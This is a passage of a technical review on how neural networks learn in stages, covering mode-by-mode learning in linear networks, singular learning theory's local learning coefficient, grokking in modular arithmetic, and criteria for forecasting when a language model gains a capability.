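If two modes have similar strengths, their random starting values can determine which one the network learns first. A mode of strength 2 that starts at a₀ = 0.001 is half learned at time 1.90, while a mode of strength 1.9 that starts at a₀ = 0.002 is half learned earlier, at time 1.80. Predicting the order in such cases requires knowing the starting weights as well as the data. If the strengths are exactly equal, a linear network with small starting weights learns the modes together.

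When the inputs are correlated, the table of correlations between inputs and outputs is no longer enough to predict learning. In the simplest case, each mode's input pattern has its own variance λ but remains uncorrelated with the others, so the modes stay separate and a approaches s/λ instead of s. Otherwise the modes interact during learning, and Kunin and colleagues have only a conjecture about the sequence. In nonlinear networks, finding the modes is a harder problem. Kunin and colleagues knew the three waves because they had put them in the task, but nobody has a comparable list of modes for the text used to train language models.

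The order also depends on the training rule. Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, replaces the singular values of each update with roughly equal ones. In the linear example, p and q would then grow at the same constant speed in every mode. With tiny starting weights and very small steps, a would be about t², so the modes of strength 1, 2 and 4 would finish at times 1, 1.41 and 2. There would be no plateaus, and the weakest mode would finish first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines how such differences between optimisers affect the tendency to learn simple solutions first.

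### Smooth curves as sums of jumps

Many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve, so the smooth loss curves often seen in large networks don't rule out this theory. Suppose a linear network has a long series of modes with strengths 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, all starting at a₀ = 0.000001. The first mode is half learned at about time 6.9 and the second at about 13.1, far enough apart to show up as separate steps. The tenth is half learned at 57.6 and the eleventh at 62.8, but each takes more than 20 units of time to rise from 10% to 90%. From about the fourth mode onwards, the rises overlap and the steps blur together.

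The mode of strength 1/n contributes about 1/(2n²) to the initial loss, so a loss of about 1/(2k) remains once the network has learned the first k modes. From t = 58 to t = 460, the network goes from the tenth mode to the hundredth, and the loss falls roughly tenfold. This part of the curve is nearly straight on logarithmic axes, as a power law would be. Real networks often show power laws when researchers increase data or computation, and Kunin and colleagues mention recent work that suggests these may arise from many small transitions.

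A smooth loss curve cannot confirm this, because processes without jumps can produce the same shape. A particular behaviour can also change greatly without a visible change in the curve. The fiftieth mode in this series accounts for only 0.0002 of an initial loss of 0.82, so a behaviour that depends on it could appear without a visible drop in loss. We would have to measure that mode separately to predict when the behaviour would appear.

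## Singular learning theory and a small language model

Researchers can track the local learning coefficient (LLC), a quantity from statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, without a list of modes. The LLC, written λ, measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around one weight setting, meaning how freely the weights can vary there with almost no increase in loss. In a small language model, the periods when the estimated λ temporarily stopped changing roughly matched changes in what the model could do. However, the theory behind λ is about Bayesian inference from a growing dataset, and researchers disagree about how much it explains about gradient descent.

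### Volume instead of curvature

The Hessian accurately describes a minimum if the loss rises quadratically in every direction. For the loss w⁴, the second derivative at 0 is zero, just as it would be if the loss didn't depend on w. With two weights, w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a Hessian of zeros at the origin, so they have the same sharpness and the same number of zero eigenvalues there. Yet the first loss has a single minimum, while the second is zero along both axes.

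Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use volume instead. Choose a small tolerance ε and take all the weights near the minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss there. As ε shrinks, their volume V shrinks too, and λ is the exponent:

V(ε) ≈ c εᵏ, with k = λ

For w², the weights between −√ε and √ε qualify. Their length is 2ε^½, so λ is ½.

| Loss | Length or area at ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.0001 | λ |
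|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.2 | 0.02 | ½ |
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.2 | ¼ |
| w₁²w₂² | 1.32 | 0.22 | ½ |

The low-loss region of w₁²w₂² is a cross along both axes. Within the square from −1 to 1, its area is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The general formula for V can include a power of log(1/ε), as it does here, but this factor changes too slowly to affect λ.

Curvature affects only the constant c. The low-loss region of 100w² is a tenth as long as that of w², but λ is still ½. Each quadratic direction adds ½ to λ, a separate quartic direction adds ¼, and a direction that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. So λ is something like half the number of weights that matter. λ also refines Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description-length argument, because specifying the weights takes about λ more bits each time a small loss tolerance is halved.

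The rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues does not apply to this definition. Sharpness changes along the curve ab = 1, but λ is ½ at every point on it. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Strictly, λ is defined at a minimum of the average loss over all the data the source could produce, rather than the loss on one training set.

### Accuracy against complexity

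Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every weight setting rather than picking one. It starts with a prior distribution over the settings. After n data points, it multiplies each setting's prior probability by e⁻ⁿᴸ, where L is that setting's average loss on the data, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior distribution.

To compare two regions of weight space, we add up the unscaled probabilities in each. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its total, so a region with a lower free energy holds more of the posterior. Watanabe's approximation is

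F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is now the loss at the region's minimum. The formula follows roughly from the definition of λ. Weights whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum lose most of their probability. The volume that remains is proportional to n to the power −λ, so the total is about e⁻ⁿᴸ times that, and taking minus the logarithm gives the two terms.

The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity. If two regions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ holds more of the posterior, a preference that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection. If their losses differ, the more accurate region eventually holds more, because n grows faster than log n.

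Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A's but a λ 10 higher. The formula favours B once 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about n = 9,100. The switch is abrupt. At 8,000 data points the formula favours A by about 19,000 to 1, and at 10,000 it favours B by about 2,700 to 1.

This transition happens as the number of data points grows. In an ordinary training run, the dataset stays the same and the weights change at each step, so we cannot use the formula alone to predict whether or when the weights will move from A to B.

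### A toy model with both kinds of transition

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of transition in a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network has 18 weights and is trained to compress six numbers into two hidden units and then reconstruct them. Only one of the six is nonzero at a time, so the network can represent more inputs than it has hidden units, which is called superposition. Each input is represented by an arrow in the plane of the two hidden units.

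Chen and colleagues proved that the stationary points include regular polygons. In the 5-gon, the network represents five inputs with arrows at equal angles and does not represent the sixth. In the 6-gon, it represents all six. The 5-gon has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7, while the 6-gon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5. The λ values differ by 1.5 because the 5-gon leaves free three weights (the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one bias) that the 6-gon fixes.

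From these values they calculated that the posterior should switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at n = 601. The calculation includes a constant for the prior, which favours small weights. Without that constant, the predicted switch would be at about n = 445, so terms the short formula omits can matter in small datasets. When they drew samples from the posterior, the switch appeared between 600 and 700 data points. Below about 400 data points, the samples became hard to classify and the formula became less reliable.

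They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 data points. The loss levelled off at values matching the loss at known stationary points, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated λ. In one transition, from a variant of the 4-gon to the 5-gon, the loss fell from 0.104 to 0.069 while λ rose by about 2. This resembles the staircase of the linear networks, where the function becomes more complex with each drop in loss.

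But Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, even though the posterior prefers the 6-gon when there are 1,000 data points. They write that there is "no *necessary* relation" between the two kinds of transition, since two regions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier. They hypothesize only that whenever training moves between two regions, the posterior also switches between them at some number of data points. Their calculations support this for most of the transitions they saw and are inconclusive for two. If true, the hypothesis rules out some transitions in training but doesn't predict which of the others will occur.

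### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used λ to study a language model with about 3 million weights. The model had two layers of attention heads, without the fully connected layers that transformers usually have between them. They trained it to predict the next token on part of the Pile, a large collection of text.

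Nobody can measure volumes directly in 3 million dimensions, so Hoogland and colleagues used an estimator designed by Lau and colleagues. It starts from a saved checkpoint and takes gradient steps with added random noise, while a weak force pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. Without that pull, this sampler would visit weights with a probability proportional to e^(−kΔ), where Δ is the rise in loss above the minimum and k is a constant that the researchers choose. The average of Δ is 1/(2k) for the loss w², 1/(4k) for w⁴, and about λ/k in general, so multiplying the average by k gives an estimate of λ. At each checkpoint, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 samplers for 200 steps each.

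They smoothed the resulting curve and placed a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of the training step was zero or nearly zero. This gave five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | Change in behaviour | Change inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | predicts the next token from the current one | none reported |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | predicts common sequences of three or four tokens | starts to use the positions of tokens |
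| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | in-context learning not yet established | some heads attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | uses earlier text to predict later text | induction heads form |
| LM5 | from 17,000 | none found | none found |

When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of the token that followed it there. It relies on heads in the first layer that attend to the previous token. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, for example, the model became better at completing the name "Dursley" after it had appeared once. To measure this ability in general, Hoogland and colleagues subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th.

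The heads that later formed this circuit had begun to work together in LM2, before this was visible in the outputs or attention patterns. That looks like a precursor, but Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit.

### Did the stages come first?

Hoogland and colleagues placed the boundaries using only the λ curve, then looked for changes in behaviour that matched them. Once they had chosen the settings, a program could place the boundaries without human judgement. This makes the result more convincing than if they had chosen the boundaries to fit the behaviours.

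The boundaries still depend on the researchers' choices of checkpoint spacing, amount of smoothing, use of logarithmic time and the slope that counts as nearly zero. Hoogland and colleagues also chose this architecture because earlier researchers had found induction heads in it, so they knew what to expect. A long search through many measures is likely to find one that changes during almost any stretch of training. A stronger test would be to place boundaries at random times and check whether the same behaviours matched them equally well.

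The pattern recurred in five runs with different starting weights and data orders. All five went through LM1 to LM4, though in three of them LM5 split into two stages. The journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), drops "drives" from the title and claims only "suggestive evidence" of a link. The weaker wording fits better, because the experiment did not change λ to test whether behaviour would change too.

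A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. It first predicted zero regardless of the examples, then learned to use them, and later became worse at handling unusually large inputs. For this model, Hoogland and colleagues compared λ directly with curvature. They found four boundaries with λ, but the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian showed only one of them. From about step 20,000, the curvature fell while λ was still rising.

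λ fell during stage LM3 in the language model and over two long stages in the regression model. This doesn't fit the staircase picture, in which networks become steadily more complex. In the regression model, many weights in the normalisation layers shrank to zero, which made other weights irrelevant and may explain part of the fall. A lower λ at the same loss would also lower the free energy, but there is no full theory of these stages.

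The smoothing uses checkpoints from both sides of a boundary, so this method can find the boundary only after training has passed it. Researchers have also applied λ to grokking, as in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), and tested whether changes in λ precede new abilities.

### How reliable are the estimates?

The best checks of a λ estimator use networks whose exact λ has been derived mathematically, such as deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues found their estimator accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers on the same kind of network and found that those based on RMSProp and Adam were more accurate and worked over a wider range of settings.

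Exact learning coefficients are known for few nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound for one class of them, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that is exact for any polynomial in two variables. The second paper also warns that without a known value, it can be hard to tell whether the sampler has run long enough. Another check is to compare samplers. Using random batches removes the guarantee that the estimate is unbiased, but *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that the estimate agreed with that of a slower standard method on a small ReLU network.

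Poor settings can produce impossible estimates of λ. Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates at very degenerate points, although λ is always positive, but the estimates still ranked the points correctly. Hoogland and colleagues describe samplers that diverged, failed to settle, or escaped to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint.

Estimating λ during training has a more basic problem, because λ is defined only at a minimum. A checkpoint halfway through training is usually not at a minimum, and the networks that Zhang and colleagues measured were far from a stationary point even at the end of training. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by using a strong enough pull towards the checkpoint, but they cannot explain why the method works away from a minimum.

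They also used a much smaller k than the theory recommends, about 21.7 for the language model. At that k, an estimate of 50 would mean that the sampled weights had an average loss 2.3 higher than the checkpoint's. That is a large rise for a language model. Because λ describes what happens as the permitted rise shrinks to zero, the shape of such a curve is more trustworthy than its absolute values.

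Training settings may also affect the comparison between networks, as they did with sharpness. When Lau and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated λ and raised test accuracy. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, found little correlation between λ and the learning rate in networks trained on handwritten digits. They did find a correlation with batch size, which they attribute to the estimator.

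### Does SGD favour degenerate points?

In online debates about singular learning theory, critics accept that degenerate points dominate the Bayesian posterior given enough data, but object that nobody has identified a mechanism that would draw SGD to such points. They can see why SGD might prefer broad valleys, but that idea is older than the theory.

The loss w₁²w₂² illustrates the disagreement. It is zero along both axes, and its most degenerate point is the origin, where they cross. Within the square from −1 to 1, the part where both weights are between −0.1 and 0.1 contains a tenth of the length of the axes. It holds 18% of the square's low-loss area at a tolerance of 0.0001 and 63% at a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰. The area near the crossing does eventually dominate, as the theory predicts, but only when the tolerance is extremely small.

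Gradient flow does not favour the crossing in this way. It keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so a run from (1, 0.5) ends at about (0.87, 0), and only runs that start with weights of equal size reach the crossing. Finite steps can push the weights inwards, because the curvature across each axis falls towards the crossing. But at a step size of η = 0.1, every point on an axis within about 3.2 of the crossing is stable. Random batches do not help if the weights on the axes fit every example perfectly, because the noise is then zero there.

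Critics also ask why it matters which point on the axes SGD reaches, since all of them compute the same function. Defenders reply that training stops short of an exact minimum. If both weights are off by 0.01, the loss is 0.00000001 near the crossing but about 0.0001 near (1, 0), so stopping near the crossing gives a better network. Critics answer that simpler arguments about counting low-loss weights give the same result. They add that if fine geometric detail were essential, networks should generalise worse when run with less precise arithmetic, and critics see no sign of this.

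Hennick and De Baerdemacker model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. In an ordinary random walk, the distance from the start grows like the square root of the number of steps. In a language model with about a million weights, they found that the distance grew roughly like the cube root. At that rate, a thousand times as many steps would take the weights 10 times as far, instead of about 32 times.

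If this process settles into a steady distribution, the probability of a weight setting in their model is proportional to e^(−L/D), where D measures how freely the weights diffuse and the learning rate is set to 1. Ignoring the prior, the Bayesian posterior is proportional to e^(−nL), which is the SGD probability raised to the power nD. SGD would therefore sample from a tempered posterior, one that favors low loss more or less strongly than the Bayesian posterior does. It would tend toward degenerate regions because they contain more low-loss weights.

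The derivation needs several conditions:

- The batches are large and the learning rate is small.
- A single number D can describe the diffusion throughout the region, which in their model requires λ to be roughly constant there.
- A steady distribution exists.
- The training method is plain SGD, because adaptive methods such as Adam can change how the weights spread during training.

In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Hennick and De Baerdemacker state this explicitly and add "if it exists" to their claim about the steady distribution.

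Their argument for a single D is weak. They assume that the noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature, so there is no noise in completely flat directions, along which the weights would have to diffuse to find more degenerate points. They then prove that the noise gets arbitrarily close to equal in all directions, but only by shrinking the learning rate or enlarging the batches until all the noise vanishes. At any actual learning rate and batch size, the noise could still be much stronger in some directions than in others.

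To test the result, they trained 500 small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more strongly than the posterior did, but after tempering, the two distributions nearly matched. This is encouraging but not independent evidence, because they chose the scale that determines D by checking which value fitted the SGD results, and they started their posterior sampler from solutions that SGD had found.

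Another of their tests is less informative than it looks. They predict that the spectral dimension, which measures how quickly the weights reach new values, will not exceed λ. But they calculate this dimension by multiplying 2λ by the measured exponent of the distance, so the prediction holds whenever that exponent is at most ½, whatever the value of λ.

The assumption of a steady distribution is the hardest to defend for large models. Hennick and De Baerdemacker show in an appendix that adding even a small constant drift to the slowing walk removes the steady distribution, unless something confines the weights. In the river-valley account of language-model pretraining, the weights are still drifting downstream when training ends.

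## Grokking in modular arithmetic

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does no better than chance on new ones. Much later, with its training accuracy unchanged, it starts to answer the new ones correctly. In the best-studied cases, the network changes fairly gradually, beginning long before test accuracy rises, although a graph of test accuracy looks like a jump from one attractor to another. Other set-ups may produce the same curve in different ways.

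### A delay of hundreds of thousands of steps

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for modular arithmetic, such as division modulo 97. The numbers were represented by arbitrary symbols, so the networks had no information about their order. The networks had two layers and about 400,000 weights, and they trained on half of the equations.

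The network answered nearly all the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the half held out for testing before step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to become nearly perfect on them. The test loss rose for most of the first 100,000 steps before it fell.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. For a table of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when training on about 25–30% of the entries, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by five to eight, while the time needed to fit the training set hardly changes. For another table, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the entries.

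Weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most of the other changes tested. But the run that took a million steps used no weight decay, in order to show how late generalisation can begin. Grokking therefore does not always require weight decay.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a grokking network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each step used the whole training set and the AdamW optimiser, a version of Adam with weight decay. The network fitted the training pairs quickly but generalised only after around 10,000 steps.

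It had learned to add by rotating points around a circle. For a frequency k, the network turns the number a into the angle 2πka/113, which it stores as a sine and a cosine. Trigonometric identities then give the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. For each possible answer c, the network computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which equals 1 when c is correct.

A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. The correct answer to 60 + 70 modulo 113 is 17, but with k = 14 the cosine is 0.998 for 25, compared with 1 for 17. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, their cosines add up to 5 for 17 and only about 1.4 for 25.

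A weighted sum of these cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Four more networks, trained with different random seeds, learned the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones.

### Progress while test accuracy was flat

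Knowing the algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how much of it was already there. They used two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the outputs. It falls as the algorithm improves.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so they survive the removal. The excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm.

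| Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The algorithm thus developed over 8,000 steps, but the test loss did not reflect this. The network still contained its memorised answers, which interfered with its outputs on new pairs. Test performance improved suddenly when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

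These measures changed before the behaviour did, but Nanda and colleagues could define them only after analysing the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes this order of work as typical. Nanda and colleagues, however, mention a variant that tries all 56 frequencies, so it does not require knowing which ones the final network uses. Someone could compute it during a new run, but would still have to know in advance that the network would learn this kind of algorithm.

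Even then, the measures would not let us predict when a run will generalise. All five runs finished memorising at about step 1,400, yet they generalised at different times. Nanda and colleagues say they lack a theory for predicting when this will happen.

### A slide along a line of perfect solutions

A model with two weights can show the same delay. Suppose it outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct output is the average of the two inputs. The only training example is (1, 1), so the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. Only one point on this line, (½, ½), gives the correct output for all inputs.

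Gradient flow takes the weights from (4, −1) to (3, −2), where they stop. The model fits its training example perfectly, but for the new input (1, 0) it outputs 3 instead of ½. If we add the weight-decay penalty ½β(w₁² + w₂²), the weights slide along the line, and the difference between them shrinks from 5 in proportion to e^(−βt).

Suppose an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.05 of the true value. The model then gets (1, 0) right once the difference falls below 0.1, which happens at time (1/β) ln 50. With β = 0.001, this is about 3,900, whereas fitting the training example took about 2. Accuracy on this input jumps from 0% to 100%, even though the weights have been moving steadily. Halving β doubles the delay. At β = 0.001, making the initial difference ten times larger adds about 2,300 to the delay.

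This model is a linear regression. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting functions. They also produced it on algorithmic datasets by adding input dimensions with spurious information.

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proved a version for neural networks. The proof covers networks whose outputs scale with a fixed power of the weights and whose starting weights are multiplied by a large number α. When the weights are this large, a tiny change in their direction changes the outputs enough to fit the data, so the network acts like a linear model whose features are fixed at the start.

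Weight decay shrinks the weights roughly like αe^(−βt), so the network has to change direction more and more to keep fitting the data. At a time of about

(1/β) ln α

the approximation with fixed features breaks down. Soon afterwards, a classifier's weights satisfy the conditions for the widest margin between the classes. For large enough α, the switch takes up only a small fraction of the time before it, so it looks sharp. The proof assumes gradient flow, outputs of zero at the start and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

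Lyu and colleagues nevertheless tested the idea on a two-layer ReLU network that learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the pairs. With weight decay β = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.002, the network fitted the training set within a million steps and generalised after roughly ten times as many. At these settings, weight decay alone takes 5 million steps to shrink the weights by a factor of e, so the delay is on the scale expected from the formula.

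The theory also predicts that if the early solution generalises and the late one does not, test accuracy should start high and then collapse. They observed this collapse, which they call "misgrokking", in a diagonal linear network trained on a dataset built to have this property. The theory therefore successfully predicted a new behaviour, although in a network and dataset chosen for the purpose.

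*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes similar dynamics, in which the weights quickly approach the set of zero-loss solutions and then drift slowly, becoming smaller.

### Fixed features, weight size and rounding

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, also attribute the delay to a change from nearly fixed features, called lazy training, to features that the network learns. They give three conditions for grokking:

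- The network starts in the lazy regime.
- Its initial features are poorly suited to the task.
- The dataset is large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that the test loss follows the training loss throughout.

Weight decay is not on this list, so the account could cover runs without it. If the lazy start causes the delay, removing the lazy start should also remove the delay. A second paper titled *Position*, about layerwise linear models, reports that Kumar and colleagues confirmed this in various settings. Smaller starting weights or larger target values can remove the lazy start.

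In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute grokking to the size of the weights. Training loss is low for all sufficiently large weights, while test loss is low only in a middle range, so a network that starts with large weights fits the training data first and generalises later. Using this idea, they induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. But weight size cannot be the full explanation, because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, a ReLU classifier can represent the same decisions at any weight size. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also calls the causal link unclear.

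Prieto and colleagues proposed in 2025 that rounding errors in the softmax, which turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities, prevent some networks from generalising. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct output exceeds the others by about 17, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1. The example then has no gradient, so the network stops learning from it. Weight decay would help by keeping the outputs small. Prieto and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that avoids the problem, and reported that networks could then grok without weight decay. These rounding errors cannot explain grokking in regression, which has no softmax, but they may explain why some classifiers need weight decay.

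The accounts differ in what they predict about the delay:

| Change | Slow drift (Lyu and colleagues) | Learned features (Kumar and colleagues) | Rounding (Prieto and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight decay | shorter, in proportion to 1/β | not required for grokking | makes generalisation possible |
| Larger starting weights | longer, in proportion to ln α | longer | no clear prediction |
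| More training data | no formula | delay disappears | no clear prediction |

Experiments support the predicted direction of each effect but do not test the 1/β and ln α formulas. In the ReLU network, scaling up the starting weights by a factor of up to 100 delayed generalisation. More weight decay made the network generalise sooner, until the penalty was so strong that training accuracy collapsed. Without weight decay, the network still generalised eventually, but gradually. Nanda and colleagues' transformers also took longer with less weight decay. With no regularisation they did not grok, unlike Power and colleagues' network, so the role of weight decay depends on the set-up.

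Nanda and colleagues varied the share of pairs used for training. Their transformer generalised without delay when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, grokked at 30–50%, and had not generalised after 40,000 steps at 10% or 20%. These results match Kumar and colleagues' condition on dataset size, though the experiment came before the theory.

Networks trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 53, only about 840 pairs, never generalised with the usual weight decay but did with five times as much. Nanda and colleagues suspect that small weights are enough to memorise so few pairs, and that favouring the algorithm therefore requires a stronger penalty. In 2023, Varma and colleagues developed the idea that memorising and generalising circuits compete. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they predicted two new behaviours and then observed them. One is ungrokking, in which a network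 that generalises stops doing so when trained further on too little data. The other is semi-grokking, a delayed rise to only partial test accuracy.

### Ranking the solutions by complexity

Among solutions that fit the training data equally well, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lowest local learning coefficient (LLC). *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Cullen and colleagues, uses the LLC to study two-layer networks with quadratic activations that learn addition modulo p.

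Each hidden unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing ones by c² changes nothing, so 3p − 1 directions per unit matter, and each adds ½ to the LLC. For a generalising solution with K units the formula is therefore

½K(3p − 1)

For a memorising solution, the paper treats the incoming weights as frozen at their initial values and obtains an LLC between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK.

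Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC, but their formulas do not establish this order. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the generalising value is about 80,900 and the memorising value is at most about 27,100, partly because the memorising formula counts only the outgoing weights. Cullen and colleagues allow for a lower generalising value if many units are effectively duplicates. With these numbers, however, it would fall below even the upper limit for memorising only if fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 units were distinct.

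The ranking therefore depends on the measured values. In 100 runs with different seeds, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell while test accuracy climbed and training accuracy stayed the same. Because the estimate uses only the training data, it might provide early warning of generalisation. However, the trace of the Hessian also peaked before the network generalised, and the two measures diverged only afterwards, when the LLC kept falling and the trace rose. In these runs, the LLC gave little warning beyond that provided by the trace, a simpler measure of curvature.

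Absolute values of the LLC are unreliable here. When Cullen and colleagues changed the sampler's settings, the estimate for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude, so they compare only values obtained with the same settings. They do confirm that the final LLC grows linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts.

Cullen and colleagues use the LLC only to rank the solutions, and say that the optimisation dynamics determine when the switch happens. In their experiments, the delay was shorter and the LLC peaked lower at higher learning rates, but they do not derive the delay from the theory.

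Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the time a network takes to grok is related to the change in free energy. The hypothesis is modeled on chemistry, where reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and their time to grok was only weakly related to the change in free energy. In a second test, on 60 toy models of superposition, the slope had the opposite sign and reversed under a different method of detecting transitions, so Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

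Even the first test is hard to interpret, because Lakkapragada counts a downward slope as support even though the paper's formula implies an upward one. The analogy with chemical reactions is also incomplete. A reaction's speed depends on the height of the barrier between two states, but the experiment measured only the difference between the states. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as future work. The calculation also needs the LLC after grokking, so it could not have predicted the delay.

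### One basin or two

A fixed update rule without randomness cannot, by definition, move a network from one basin of attraction to another. Nanda and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues used the full training set at every step in their main runs, so the networks in those runs did not change basins, regardless of what happened to test accuracy.

The memorising solution was not an attractor in these runs either. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the sum of squared weights fell throughout the plateau in test loss, and the excluded loss rose smoothly, so the weights were moving while the training loss stayed flat. This evidence fits a slow drift through connected low-loss solutions much better than a long stationary period followed by a jump. In the two-weight example, a jump between basins is impossible because weight decay leaves only one minimum.

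The case is less clear with random batches, which could push the weights over a barrier. Cullen and colleagues trained with batches of 128 examples, and the LLC could fall whether the weights crossed a barrier or moved downhill without crossing one. One could test this directly by saving the network during the plateau and continuing to train it on the full dataset at a small learning rate. If it still generalised, it would not have needed the batch noise to cross a barrier.

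The original million-step run is even harder to classify, because it used random batches and no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues mention two proposals for such cases. One is a random walk among solutions that fit the data. The other is the slingshot mechanism, a recurring instability in adaptive optimisers that may act as regularisation. Slingshots also complicated their runs with two-layer transformers. More than one kind of dynamics can therefore produce the pattern in training and test curves that is called grokking.

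Language-model pretraining usually lacks the conditions for this pattern. The model sees most of its text so few times that its training loss nearly measures performance on new text, so it cannot fall far below the test loss. A delay could still occur for a narrow skill if the model sees the same few examples repeatedly, but it would barely affect the average loss, as with the weak modes of a linear network. Nanda and colleagues' measures would not help detect such a delay, because they apply to one algorithm in small networks and took extensive manual analysis to construct.

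## Forecasting when a language model gains a capability

Nanda and colleagues could trace a grokking network's progress before its test accuracy rose, but only because they had already analysed the finished network. A forecast has to be made before anyone knows the outcome of the run. Researchers can now make such forecasts for one capability in small language models, the ability to copy a pattern from earlier in the text. Broader claims have weaker support because some rely on signals that appear whether or not the capability follows, and others rely on tests that a simpler forecast might also have passed.

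### What counts as a forecast

To forecast a capability, researchers must choose a signal and its threshold before the training run instead of searching for a match afterwards, and compute the signal from only the checkpoints saved so far. They also need to know how much warning the signal gives and how often it crosses the threshold when the model never gains the capability. The signal should predict the capability better than watching or extrapolating the loss curve does.

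*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) scores forecasts on similar requirements. The event to be forecast is the first time a behavioural score crosses a fixed level. The alarm can go off once in each training run, and its lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the event. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs that set off the alarm among those that never gain the capability. Ordinary training produces few runs without the capability, so Howe made some by removing something it needs from the data or the architecture.

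A signal's accuracy means little without its lead time and false-alarm rate. A signal that appears only when the capability does will correctly rank any set of runs by when they gain it, but it gives no warning. In Howe's grokking experiments, one signal gave a lead of 34,200 steps in the first tests, but then appeared in new runs that never generalised. Early-warning claims about misalignment have to meet the same standard.

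### Induction heads

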